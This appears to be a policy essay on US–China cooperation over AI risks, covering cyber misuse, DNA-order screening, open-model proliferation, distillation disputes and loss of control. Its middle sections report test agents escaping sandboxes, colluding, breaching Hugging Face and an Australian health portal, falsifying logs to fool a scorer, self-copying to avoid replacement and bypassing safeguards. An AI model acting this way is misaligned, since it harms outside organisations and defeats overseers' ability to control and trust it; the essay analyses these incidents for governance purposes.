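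Safety arbitrage applies to hacking too. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated company network. The task had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The best American models reached step 28.5, but the testers had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. A real company might have resisted the attack better, since nobody was defending the simulated network. Still, a criminal could choose a weaker model that did not refuse over stronger ones that might. Moonshot may have limited that option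 since then, as Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October that Kimi was curbing offensive cyber use.

Washington and Beijing would find it harder to treat hacking as a common threat, because each often suspects that the other is behind it. ARI's *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025* (2025) calls the first reported espionage campaign in which AI did much of the work "allegedly state-backed". Anthropic, whose model the hackers used, blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operation. Chinese authorities have in turn accused American intelligence agencies of hacking.

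A government that employs or tolerates hackers benefits from some of the attacks that the other wants to stop. Even when the attackers are ordinary criminals, the victim's government may be unable to tell. Qi and Zheng, two of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings collection, stress that such attacks are hard to attribute, and Zheng thinks AI makes this harder. A government that suspects the other of involvement will also hesitate to explain how it identified an attacker, since the explanation might help the attacker's employer. There is more room for cooperation against fraud and extortion than against espionage, but the two governments would first have to agree in each case that it was only a crime.

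### What American and Chinese experts have agreed on biology

Experts have gone further on biological weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) run a Track II dialogue on biosecurity. In January 2025 its participants discussed the oversight of dangerous research, the screening of DNA orders and safeguards for AI in the life sciences, according to NTI (2025).

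The two organisations later set out shared priorities in a joint statement published by NTI. They describe the misuse of biology by non-state actors as "a challenge that no country can manage alone", which is the second premise of the argument for joint management. They want countries to assess together the risks of AI in biology, and to build technical guardrails for AI tools used in that field. They also agree that nobody should create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature.

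They were building on some earlier agreement. In 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles for codes of conduct that cover topics such as research ethics, safety training and the public communication of results. The guidelines are voluntary and address working scientists, so they would do little to stop a terrorist.

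The joint statement's most practical proposal is to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Scientists can order DNA from these companies by specifying its sequence. Screening means checking whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. According to The Diplomat's article, non-proliferation experts favour a check at this point because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical material. Screening can therefore stop an attacker whichever AI model gave the advice, even one with its safeguards removed.

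Screening is also open to safety arbitrage, because a buyer turned away in one country may find a less careful supplier in another. This resembles the weakest-link problem described earlier and gives both countries a good reason to act. According to Goldsmith's *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, few international or domestic standards exist for this kind of screening. NTI and CACDA would let each country fit the requirement to its own laws and practices. That should make the requirement easier to adopt, but it could also leave differences for a buyer to exploit.

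### Suspicion, self-protection and unequal exposure

Each government has accused the other of dangerous biological work. American officials have questioned whether China complies with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons. Chinese officials have demanded an investigation of the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Goldsmith points out that the convention has no system for verifying compliance, so neither government can use it to settle its doubts.

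Such suspicion limits what the two can share. Neither government would want to give the other a detailed account of how AI might help someone make a pathogen, because it would interest a state weapons programme as much as a terrorist. But both could require companies to screen DNA orders without exchanging such research. Despite their suspicion, the two may still share an interest in stopping terrorists. As Goldsmith argues, even states with their own weapons programmes have no interest in letting these capabilities spread unchecked.

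The COVID-19 pandemic is a more troubling precedent. It did enormous harm in both countries, whatever its origin, and an article in The Diplomat expressed hope that joint work on biological risks would signal a fresh start. Yet the pandemic left the two governments more distrustful of each other, partly because they disagreed about who was to blame. After an attack with an engineered pathogen, they might well quarrel in the same way over where it began and whose AI model the attackers had used. If so, they would have to agree on precautions beforehand, because they could not count on an attack to bring them together.

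The pandemic is also some evidence against the claim that each country can protect itself. China's very strict border controls and quarantine rules held back the virus for almost three years and gave the government time to vaccinate people, but infections spread across the country when the controls ended in December 2022. Domestic defences come closer to being enough against toxins, although an attacker could still use a foreign model to make one.

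Terrorists may not threaten the two countries equally, and the governments do not always agree on who the terrorists are. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, which Beijing blames for attacks in Xinjiang, from one of its terrorism lists. Unequal exposure matters less if the weapon spreads. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a biological attack is 0.4% in one country and 0.1% in the other. If the weapon is a toxin, the first country faces four times the danger. If it is a disease with a 90% chance of spreading from either country to the other, the yearly risks become about 0.49% (0.4 plus 90% of 0.1) and 0.46% (0.1 plus 90% of 0.4). The less exposed government would then have almost as much reason as its rival to prevent an attack, even if it expected the terrorists to strike the other country.

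## Is an AI system that escapes control a danger to both?

An AI system that escapes control could harm both countries, but the two governments may disagree about whose system it is likely to be. Terrorists are outsiders to both countries, whereas a runaway AI would probably come from a leading laboratory, and most of those are American or Chinese. The laboratory's own country gets most of the profit and prestige from moving fast, while the rest of the world bears part of the risk.

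The incentives also differ from those for misuse. Safety arbitrage makes each country's safeguards against misuse depend on the other's, but better controls in American laboratories make an American accident less likely whatever Chinese laboratories do. This is the variant of the worked example in which contributions add up. In that variant, a state guards only if the lead it gives up is worth less than 1. The state ignores the benefit to its rival, whose expected loss would fall by 4 without the rival giving up anything.

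In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models being tested had broken into other organisations' computers, so officials could no longer treat such accidents as hypothetical.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of OpenAI's test of its agents' hacking ability. The test had 898 tasks that involved breaking into software, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. Its models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and some may have had no solution, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

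OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had managed to exchange over 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers and obtaining some private data. Other agents later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

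The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could get passing marks on impossible tasks. This also explains most of the log falsification in the early news reports. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not their human supervisors. The falsified entries appeared in about 7% of the transcripts and were small trials, though the investigators could not rule out having missed larger ones. The agents gained nothing from these efforts because OpenAI's scorer never made the check they were trying to defeat.

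Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. A few refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on their shared message board at the time quickly joined in.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but the company chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts and described those tools as often unreliable. They did not study whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

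### The Australian portal and other breaches

In June an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public spending on medicines for an internal test. It accessed unpublished statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company noticed the breach in August and told the Australian authorities on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox.

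Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later, while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, and said he had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The breach may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the Medicare breach was not very sophisticated. He agreed that the government might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email.

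Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI代理被指首现“失控”行为* mentions a separate case in which one of Anthropic's models sent American police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

### How close was this to a lasting loss of control?

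OpenAI stopped the test runs once it understood what was happening. Its account does not describe any model copying itself to computers elsewhere or resisting being switched off. The agents continued for more than a week mainly because the people who could have stopped them did not know what the agents were doing. In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance.

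Better supervision might therefore have prevented the attack. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT.

But a laboratory has to test a new model before it knows which safeguards the model needs, and OpenAI had reduced its safeguards to measure what its models could do. The most dangerous period may therefore come before release, when outsiders know least. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A more capable group of agents, left unsupervised for a week, might do something its developer could not undo,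 such as copying itself to computers the developer does not control. None of the 2026 incidents went that far.

### Have Chinese agents done the same?

For most of 2026, the public record contained no comparable Chinese case. *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, in The Straits Times, says Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. Reuters did find at least 20 studies and evaluations since 2025 in which agents, many running on Chinese models, had deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. In one simulated business tender, agents using three Chinese models made at least one false claim in 84–88% of sessions, and American models gave similar results.

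Some cases went beyond such experiments. ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, connected to an outside computer without instructions and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency before security systems stopped it. DeepSeek disclosed in September that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and bypass safeguards.

A more widely reported Chinese "escape" was mostly a tester's mistake. In August the American start-up Frontier Security announced that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in the test environment to find the answers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Two days later Frontier Security acknowledged that it had left GitHub on the list of sites the model was allowed to visit, as AI Under Heaven's *Who's Afraid of Kimi-K3?* explains. In October The Korea Times' opinion column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) still cited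 the episode as evidence that escape was not only an American risk.

That evidence came in a minor form a little over a week later, when a volunteer research group called Swarmchasers reported on 14 October that agents on Tencent's cloud service had made 2,818 attempts to get information from Amap, a mapping service owned by Alibaba. The information they sought included the most popular entrance to Chengdu Zoo. When Amap blocked their routine requests, the agents tried other methods, most of which also failed. Two days later, Tencent confirmed that agents in its tests of other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it had not intended. This seems to be the first such admission by a major Chinese company, according to The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*.

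The American incidents were far more serious, but the two countries' records are hard to compare. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Reuters that Chinese incidents might go unreported. Outsiders exposed the Tencent case, and the company commented only afterwards. American companies also face more public scrutiny and more pressure from their employees.

### Why both governments have reason to worry

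Agents search for answers online regardless of national borders. OpenAI's agents reached Australian government sites because they were trying to answer questions about Australia, and a question about Chinese hospitals or power stations could have led them to Chinese systems. The damage would also reach the developer's own country, as it did when agents took over part of OpenAI's network.

An accident could also look like an attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge its part until 21 July. Australia waited about three months to learn of the Medicare breach and, as an American ally, complained to the company. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry whose staff traced the intruder to American computers, Chinese authorities might well have assumed it was espionage, since they already accuse American intelligence agencies of hacking.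 Washington would have had trouble persuading them otherwise, because a government that had spied would also deny it. The risk would be greatest if an agent got into the systems that control nuclear weapons. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that word of such an incident should quickly reach both leaders.

The Chinese Communist Party has its own reason to fear an uncontrollable AI system. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the party's core interest is staying in power, and that an AI causing nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. This is an American think tank's inference about Chinese leaders' motives, but it fits their long record of suppressing anything that might disrupt public order.

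Scientists from both countries have voiced this fear jointly. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings, have brought together Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao and Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A year later, researchers at Fudan University reported an experiment in which a system built on an Alibaba model copied itself without being instructed to, after coming across information that it would be replaced.

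At their Venice meeting in September 2024, the participants warned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all humanity, and they asked governments to prepare together for emergencies. They issued another statement on human control in Shanghai in July 2025. These statements show that Chinese and Western experts can describe the danger in the same words. The statements are weaker evidence of what most experts think, because scientists who attend such meetings are usually worried already.

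### Whose laboratories are the problem?

The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing probably believes it has its own laboratories under control, and sees more danger in an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. If so, the party's self-interest would lead it to want more caution from American companies, but it would see less need for new limits on Chinese ones.

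Americans can make the opposite complaint. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on a visit to China's main AI conference, found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. An American official can point to this and a Chinese official to Hugging Face, and each can conclude that the other side should act first. Both would then fear loss of control but disagree about who should bear the burden of preventing it.

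Some people in China think the problem has not yet reached them. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, said in September that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks" that worry American companies, though he also called for a balance between development and safety. If the problem has not reached China yet, it may soon. Chinese internet regulators told a foreign diplomat in July that Kimi K3 was about three to six months behind the leading American models, according to the Reuters investigation. The Tencent case also makes it harder to call unruly agents an American problem, even if those agents did little harm.

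### What counts as losing control?

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that Chinese writers use "loss of control" in several senses. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, states that the term has no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. Writers generally treat it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on what they think control requires.

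In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July speech about AI, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains that "control" in Chinese policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the speech, Xi used *shikong*, the Chinese term for loss of control, apparently for the first time about AI specifically. Arcesati was not sure that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. An essay published the day before the speech in the party's leading theoretical journal had suggested a broader concern with preserving human judgement and power.

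English usage is also loose. In Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*, Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the Swarmchasers researchers, roughly defines a "rogue" agent as one that acts outside the bounds of its task. By that definition, the agents asking about Chengdu Zoo were rogue, and Lianhe Zaobao, a Chinese-language newspaper in Singapore, described them as *shikong* in its headline.

The two governments could therefore both promise to prevent loss of control but mean different things by it. Beijing might consider a chatbot out of control if it repeatedly produced banned political content, while Washington would see a failure of censorship. The governments would find it easier to agree on a list of specific events, such as an AI agent entering another organisation's computers without permission, than on a general definition.

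### How likely is a catastrophe?

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has estimated a 10–20% chance that it will do so within three decades, according to *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has long dismissed such fears. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

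These figures are opinions, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check them against. The 2026 incidents are better evidence that agents can cause unintended harm than that they could end human life. Zeng Yi, a Chinese researcher who takes the extreme risk seriously, makes a claim that doesn't depend on a percentage. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, he told a panel convened by US Senator Bernie Sanders in April that there was no scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk.

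The disagreement matters less for sharing warnings than for slowing AI development. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, gave VOA the example of an agent that accidentally shuts down a hospital. A government that finds the idea of extinction absurd could still want a warning about that, and giving one takes little effort. A government would need to believe in a much larger danger before it agreed to slow the development of its best models, because it would be giving up far more.

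## Would both gain from keeping dangerous AI out of third parties' hands?

Keeping dangerous AI away from third parties, meaning anyone other than the United States and China, would be a smaller sacrifice for the two governments than slowing their own development, because each could keep its best models. Both would gain if terrorists and criminals never obtained the most dangerous capabilities. They agree much less about other states, since each wants foreign governments and companies to use its technology. China would also have to give up more than the United States, because its leading developers publish models that their American competitors would keep closed. Some American officials regard China as the main source of the problem.

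### How capabilities spread

Dangerous capabilities can reach third parties by four main routes. A developer may publish a model's weights. Someone may steal weights that a developer meant to keep secret. Someone may copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. This requires only user accounts, though often thousands of them, and no access to the original weights. A buyer may also purchase advanced chips, or rent them through a cloud service, to train or run a model.

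Even someone who gets a model free needs computing power to run it. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A terrorist group that downloaded K3 would probably have to rent computers, which would give a cloud company some chance of noticing.

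| Route | Where American and Chinese interests meet | Where they part |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Criminals could turn a downloaded model against either country | Chinese developers depend on open release far more than the leading American ones |
| Theft of weights | Both want to keep weights from criminals and disloyal staff | Each has reason to want the other's secrets |
| Distillation | Criminals could make an unguarded copy of a strong model | Washington accuses Chinese companies of using it to steal American technology |
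| Chips and cloud access | Neither wants terrorists to have large amounts of computing power | American controls are aimed at China itself |

The United States and China share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from non-state actors, but they have little shared interest in keeping it from other states, which are potential customers and allies. The Center for American Progress describes Xi's World AI Cooperation Organization as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, the Trump administration's international AI supply-chain initiative. The Trump administration worries that Russian military intelligence could misuse American models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. China, a close partner of Russia, has less reason to worry about this. If the two governments tried to list which states may have advanced AI, they would probably disagree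 almost immediately.

### The case for a joint policy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a detailed American proposal, recommends that governments treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. The chips could also report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach known landmarks. This method is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that is usually enough to identify the country.

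Developers would protect their model weights against terrorists and insiders, and would verify their customers' identities. A verified virologist could then use capabilities withheld from anonymous users.

Washington would encourage Beijing to keep track of its own chips for the same reason it once helped Russia secure its nuclear material. If the chips went missing, neither government would know who had them.

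Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They think publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction is potentially far more dangerous than the two powers spying on each other, because terrorists are much more likely than a rival government to use it for a biological attack. They do not try to prevent that spying, because they think securing laboratories against a rival superpower could take years and would drive out the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies.

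Such a ban would not require either side to share secrets with the other. But the rest of their strategy could make Beijing suspicious. It relies on each power being able to spy on and sabotage the other's most threatening AI projects, which is supposed to deter both from racing for dominance. A Chinese official might wonder whether the United States would also use a register of China's chips to choose targets for sabotage.

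In his essay in the Brookings collection, Zheng also wants to keep the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors, but by different means. He rejects broad "technology denial regimes" and doubts that controls on materials can work for AI as they did for nuclear weapons, because models, data and computing power are already spread across civilian industry. He would have the two countries first agree on red lines, as Biden and Xi did in Lima over nuclear weapons, and then take them to the United Nations.

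The disagreement over chips will be hard to settle, since the United States already uses chip controls against China. A ban on releasing AI with expert virology skills fits both versions better, because it covers one catastrophic use and does not limit how capable either country's AI may become.

### How far behind are open models?

Washington and Beijing could together cover most of the world's top AI models, since Chan writes that American and Chinese laboratories develop and operate the vast majority of them. Chen (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* that when Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared, the testing company Vals AI ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

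The best open models trail the best closed ones by months. CAISI's comparison put GLM-5.2 about six months behind, and Chinese regulators privately estimated that Kimi K3 was three to six months behind. The gap seems wider in some fields. K3's hacking and mathematical skills lagged well behind its general scores, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Nobody has published a comparable figure for biology, where a long delay would be most valuable.

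If these estimates are right, keeping American models closed delays an attacker by less than a year in most fields, so Washington has a reason to want Beijing's help. Beijing also has a reason to limit the most dangerous releases, because a criminal can use a Chinese model against Chinese targets.

### Why Chinese companies publish their models

Open release has served Chinese companies well. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls openness China's "secret sauce". Webster explains that open release attracts investors and staff, puts Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may create goodwill towards China. It also suits companies that are short of chips and struggle to serve many users while training their next model, because other people can run the released model on their own computers. Customers can also keep sensitive data on their own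 servers.

A general ban on open release would therefore take away one of China's main ways of competing while requiring little change from OpenAI or Anthropic, which already keep their best models closed. In the earlier worked example, r would be large for China and might be negative for the United States. Zheng expects cooperation against non-state actors to have little effect on the balance of power. That is plausible if both countries train models to refuse certain requests, but much less so if they stop releasing models openly. A ban limited to models that failed a test for dangerous biological skills would hurt China far less, at least until its best general models began to fail the test.

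### Kimi K3 and the distillation dispute

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling American models, including Fable. The Insider reports that he said the company had set up an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing the models to avoid detection. He also accused it of acquiring servers with restricted Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the alleged distillation a "heist".

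Moonshot denied the accusation, according to *CNN*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of CNN's reporting. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts objected that the officials had not justified their claims and that copyright does not protect a model's outputs. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between Fable's public release on 1 July and K3's launch.

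Xian's reply is weaker than it sounds. Fable had been available for part of June, before a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw it. Moonshot could also have distilled older models. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 3.4 million of these to Moonshot.

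Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that its training data included text written by Claude, but Moonshot could have collected that text online, where people post a great deal of it. The public evidence makes some distillation likely, but it doesn't establish how much of K3's ability came from distillation rather than Moonshot's own engineering.

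For nonproliferation, it matters most whether distillation copies a dangerous skill without its safeguards. Both governments could object to a criminal gang doing that. But Kratsios was complaining about a commercial rival, and Beijing, which has called such charges "groundless", is unlikely to sign an agreement that treats its own companies as thieves. Meanwhile, American companies have begun to defend themselves. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), in October Anthropic stopped letting users edit conversation history, to make its models' reasoning harder to extract.

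### Washington has threatened more than it has done

By June 2026 a panel of American agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). After K3 appeared, officials considered sanctioning Chinese makers of open models and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them. They backed down when much of Silicon Valley protested, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

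On 4 August the White House told American companies that it would exempt open-weight models, including Chinese ones, from its new voluntary testing programme (The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). Zhou found that, as of mid-October, the government had still not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. The Center for American Progress concludes that Chinese models face far fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones. The reasons in these reports are diplomatic and commercial, so we can infer little from the decisions about whether officials think the models are safe.

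Bessent's comments in November suggest that the two countries would not both gain. In August he had said that talks with China would cover keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. But on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, he told CNBC that the models that had spread around the world were mostly Chinese, that any AI-based attack now came from them and that they were dangerous, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. He said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead, but that this competition did not rule out agreements with Beijing.

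Bessent's claim about attacks is wrong as stated, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and a criminal used Claude and Codex to break into 14 companies. A stronger claim would be that a company can close a criminal's account but cannot disable a downloaded copy of a model. That applies equally to open-weight models from American companies.

### Might Beijing limit open release?

Observers have long predicted that the Chinese government would stop open releases once dissidents could use the models against it. Webster doubts this, because China's online surveillance would probably catch anyone who tried to organise on a large scale. He thinks a growing risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds. Xi called for both openness and "controllability" in his July speech, which Webster takes to mean that the government has not decided how to balance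 them.

Around the time of the speech, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones. According to The Straits Times, officials also discussed making it an offence under China's national security law to steal or leak AI technology. Chinese companies now have secrets of their own to protect, so Beijing may come to take theft more seriously.

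On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry and Science Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict the weights of models that have at least two trillion parameters, which K3 exceeds, and of models that rank among the world's top ten. A further threshold is 10²⁶ computing operations (Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026)). Press reports differ on whether the controls would apply to a large model only if it was also trained on "important data". A ministry spokesperson cited the risk of non-state actors attacking critical infrastructure, which is close to what Washington says it fears (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)).

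The draft restricts open models much less than these thresholds suggest. It exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports that involve open-source AI. Companies had to register covered exports at once, without waiting for the final rules. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that, within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the account also said AI companies could keep selling their products as usual.

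The controls would let Beijing legally block a dangerous release, but so far it has shown little intention of using them that way. Size and ranking are also poor measures of danger. The thresholds might miss a small model trained to design pathogens, yet they would require a licence for a huge model that was useless to terrorists. ChinaTalk notes that China has recently used the same export list mainly for technologies that give it leverage over other countries, such as rare-earth processing. If that is also the aim here, the controls may do more to strengthen China's bargaining position than to keep dangerous AI from spreading.

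### A cartel of two?

The rest of the world could see a joint policy as a cartel in which the two countries with the best AI decide what everyone else may have. Many developers outside the two countries depend on Chinese open models, and Shivam warns that the controls in the October draft could create uncertainty for Indian companies that use DeepSeek and Qwen. In an essay for Brookings, Qi Haotian warns that a narrow focus on restriction could create barriers for developing economies and widen the technology gap.

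Some supporters of open models make a similar argument about companies. During the summer's dispute in Washington, OpenAI and Anthropic cited national security when they pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would use the restrictions to secure their own market position, and replied that open models speed up innovation and help defenders. These four companies have their own interests too, since Nvidia, for example, sells chips that people use to run open models.

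Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, so they reject the claim that open AI favours defenders, at least in those areas. Qi adds that many developing countries are especially exposed to cybercrime and lack the means to respond, so they too would suffer if dangerous capabilities spread. He wants the United States and China to pair any safeguards with technical help for these countries. Zheng's plan to involve the United Nations would give them a say.

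Another possible reply is that foreigners could still use the restricted models online, but they might not find this reassuring after what happened in June. The American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, and because the company could not check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everybody. A business in Mumbai that had built its products on Fable would have lost access overnight, whereas a downloaded copy of Qwen would have kept working.

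Whether the two governments would be acting as a cartel therefore depends on what they forbid. India would lose little from a ban on publishing models with expert skill in virology, but a great deal from an agreement between Washington and Beijing to withhold every model with more than two trillion parameters.

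## How highly does Washington rank these risks?

American officials want to protect the country from dangerous AI and also to stay ahead of China, and their priorities are easiest to see when the two aims conflict. Official statements are the weakest evidence of how a government ranks a risk, because officials can issue warnings without acting on them and choose their words to suit an audience. The money and staff it assigns are better evidence, though budgets may reflect the worries of an earlier year. A rule that delays an American product costs an American company money, so a government that imposes one is probably serious about the risk. The hardest test is whether the government will make concessions in another field, such as trade, for the sake of AI safety.

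### What officials have said

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated biological misuse as a real danger, warning that AI could help malicious people make pathogens. It proposed that institutions with federal research money should order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It also called for the government to test the most capable models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To address loss of control, it mainly proposed a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, partly because the armed forces cannot rely on systems that behave unpredictably.

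All this was part of a plan to win a race. The administration's stated aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as quoted in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*.

Bessent was just as direct in rejecting calls to slow AI development. "We can't pause," he said at a public event on 8 September 2026. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress noted that his reason depended on what China would do, so Chinese cooperation might change his mind, though the Center acknowledged that he might not be persuaded. His words fit either an assurance game, in which the United States would pause if it were confident that China would too, or a prisoner's dilemma, in which it would continue even then.

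Bessent sounded more cooperative in his November speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations. He said the two countries should show how to reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", but should also "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sputnik reported that he also said the new dialogue had begun at Trump's direction. The Treasury released the text on 11 November, making the speech an official statement of policy, but it gave no start date or procedure for the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

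Trump has been less consistent. When he agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the APEC summit on 19 November, he said superintelligence was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). He then spoke of working with Xi on "joint guardrails".

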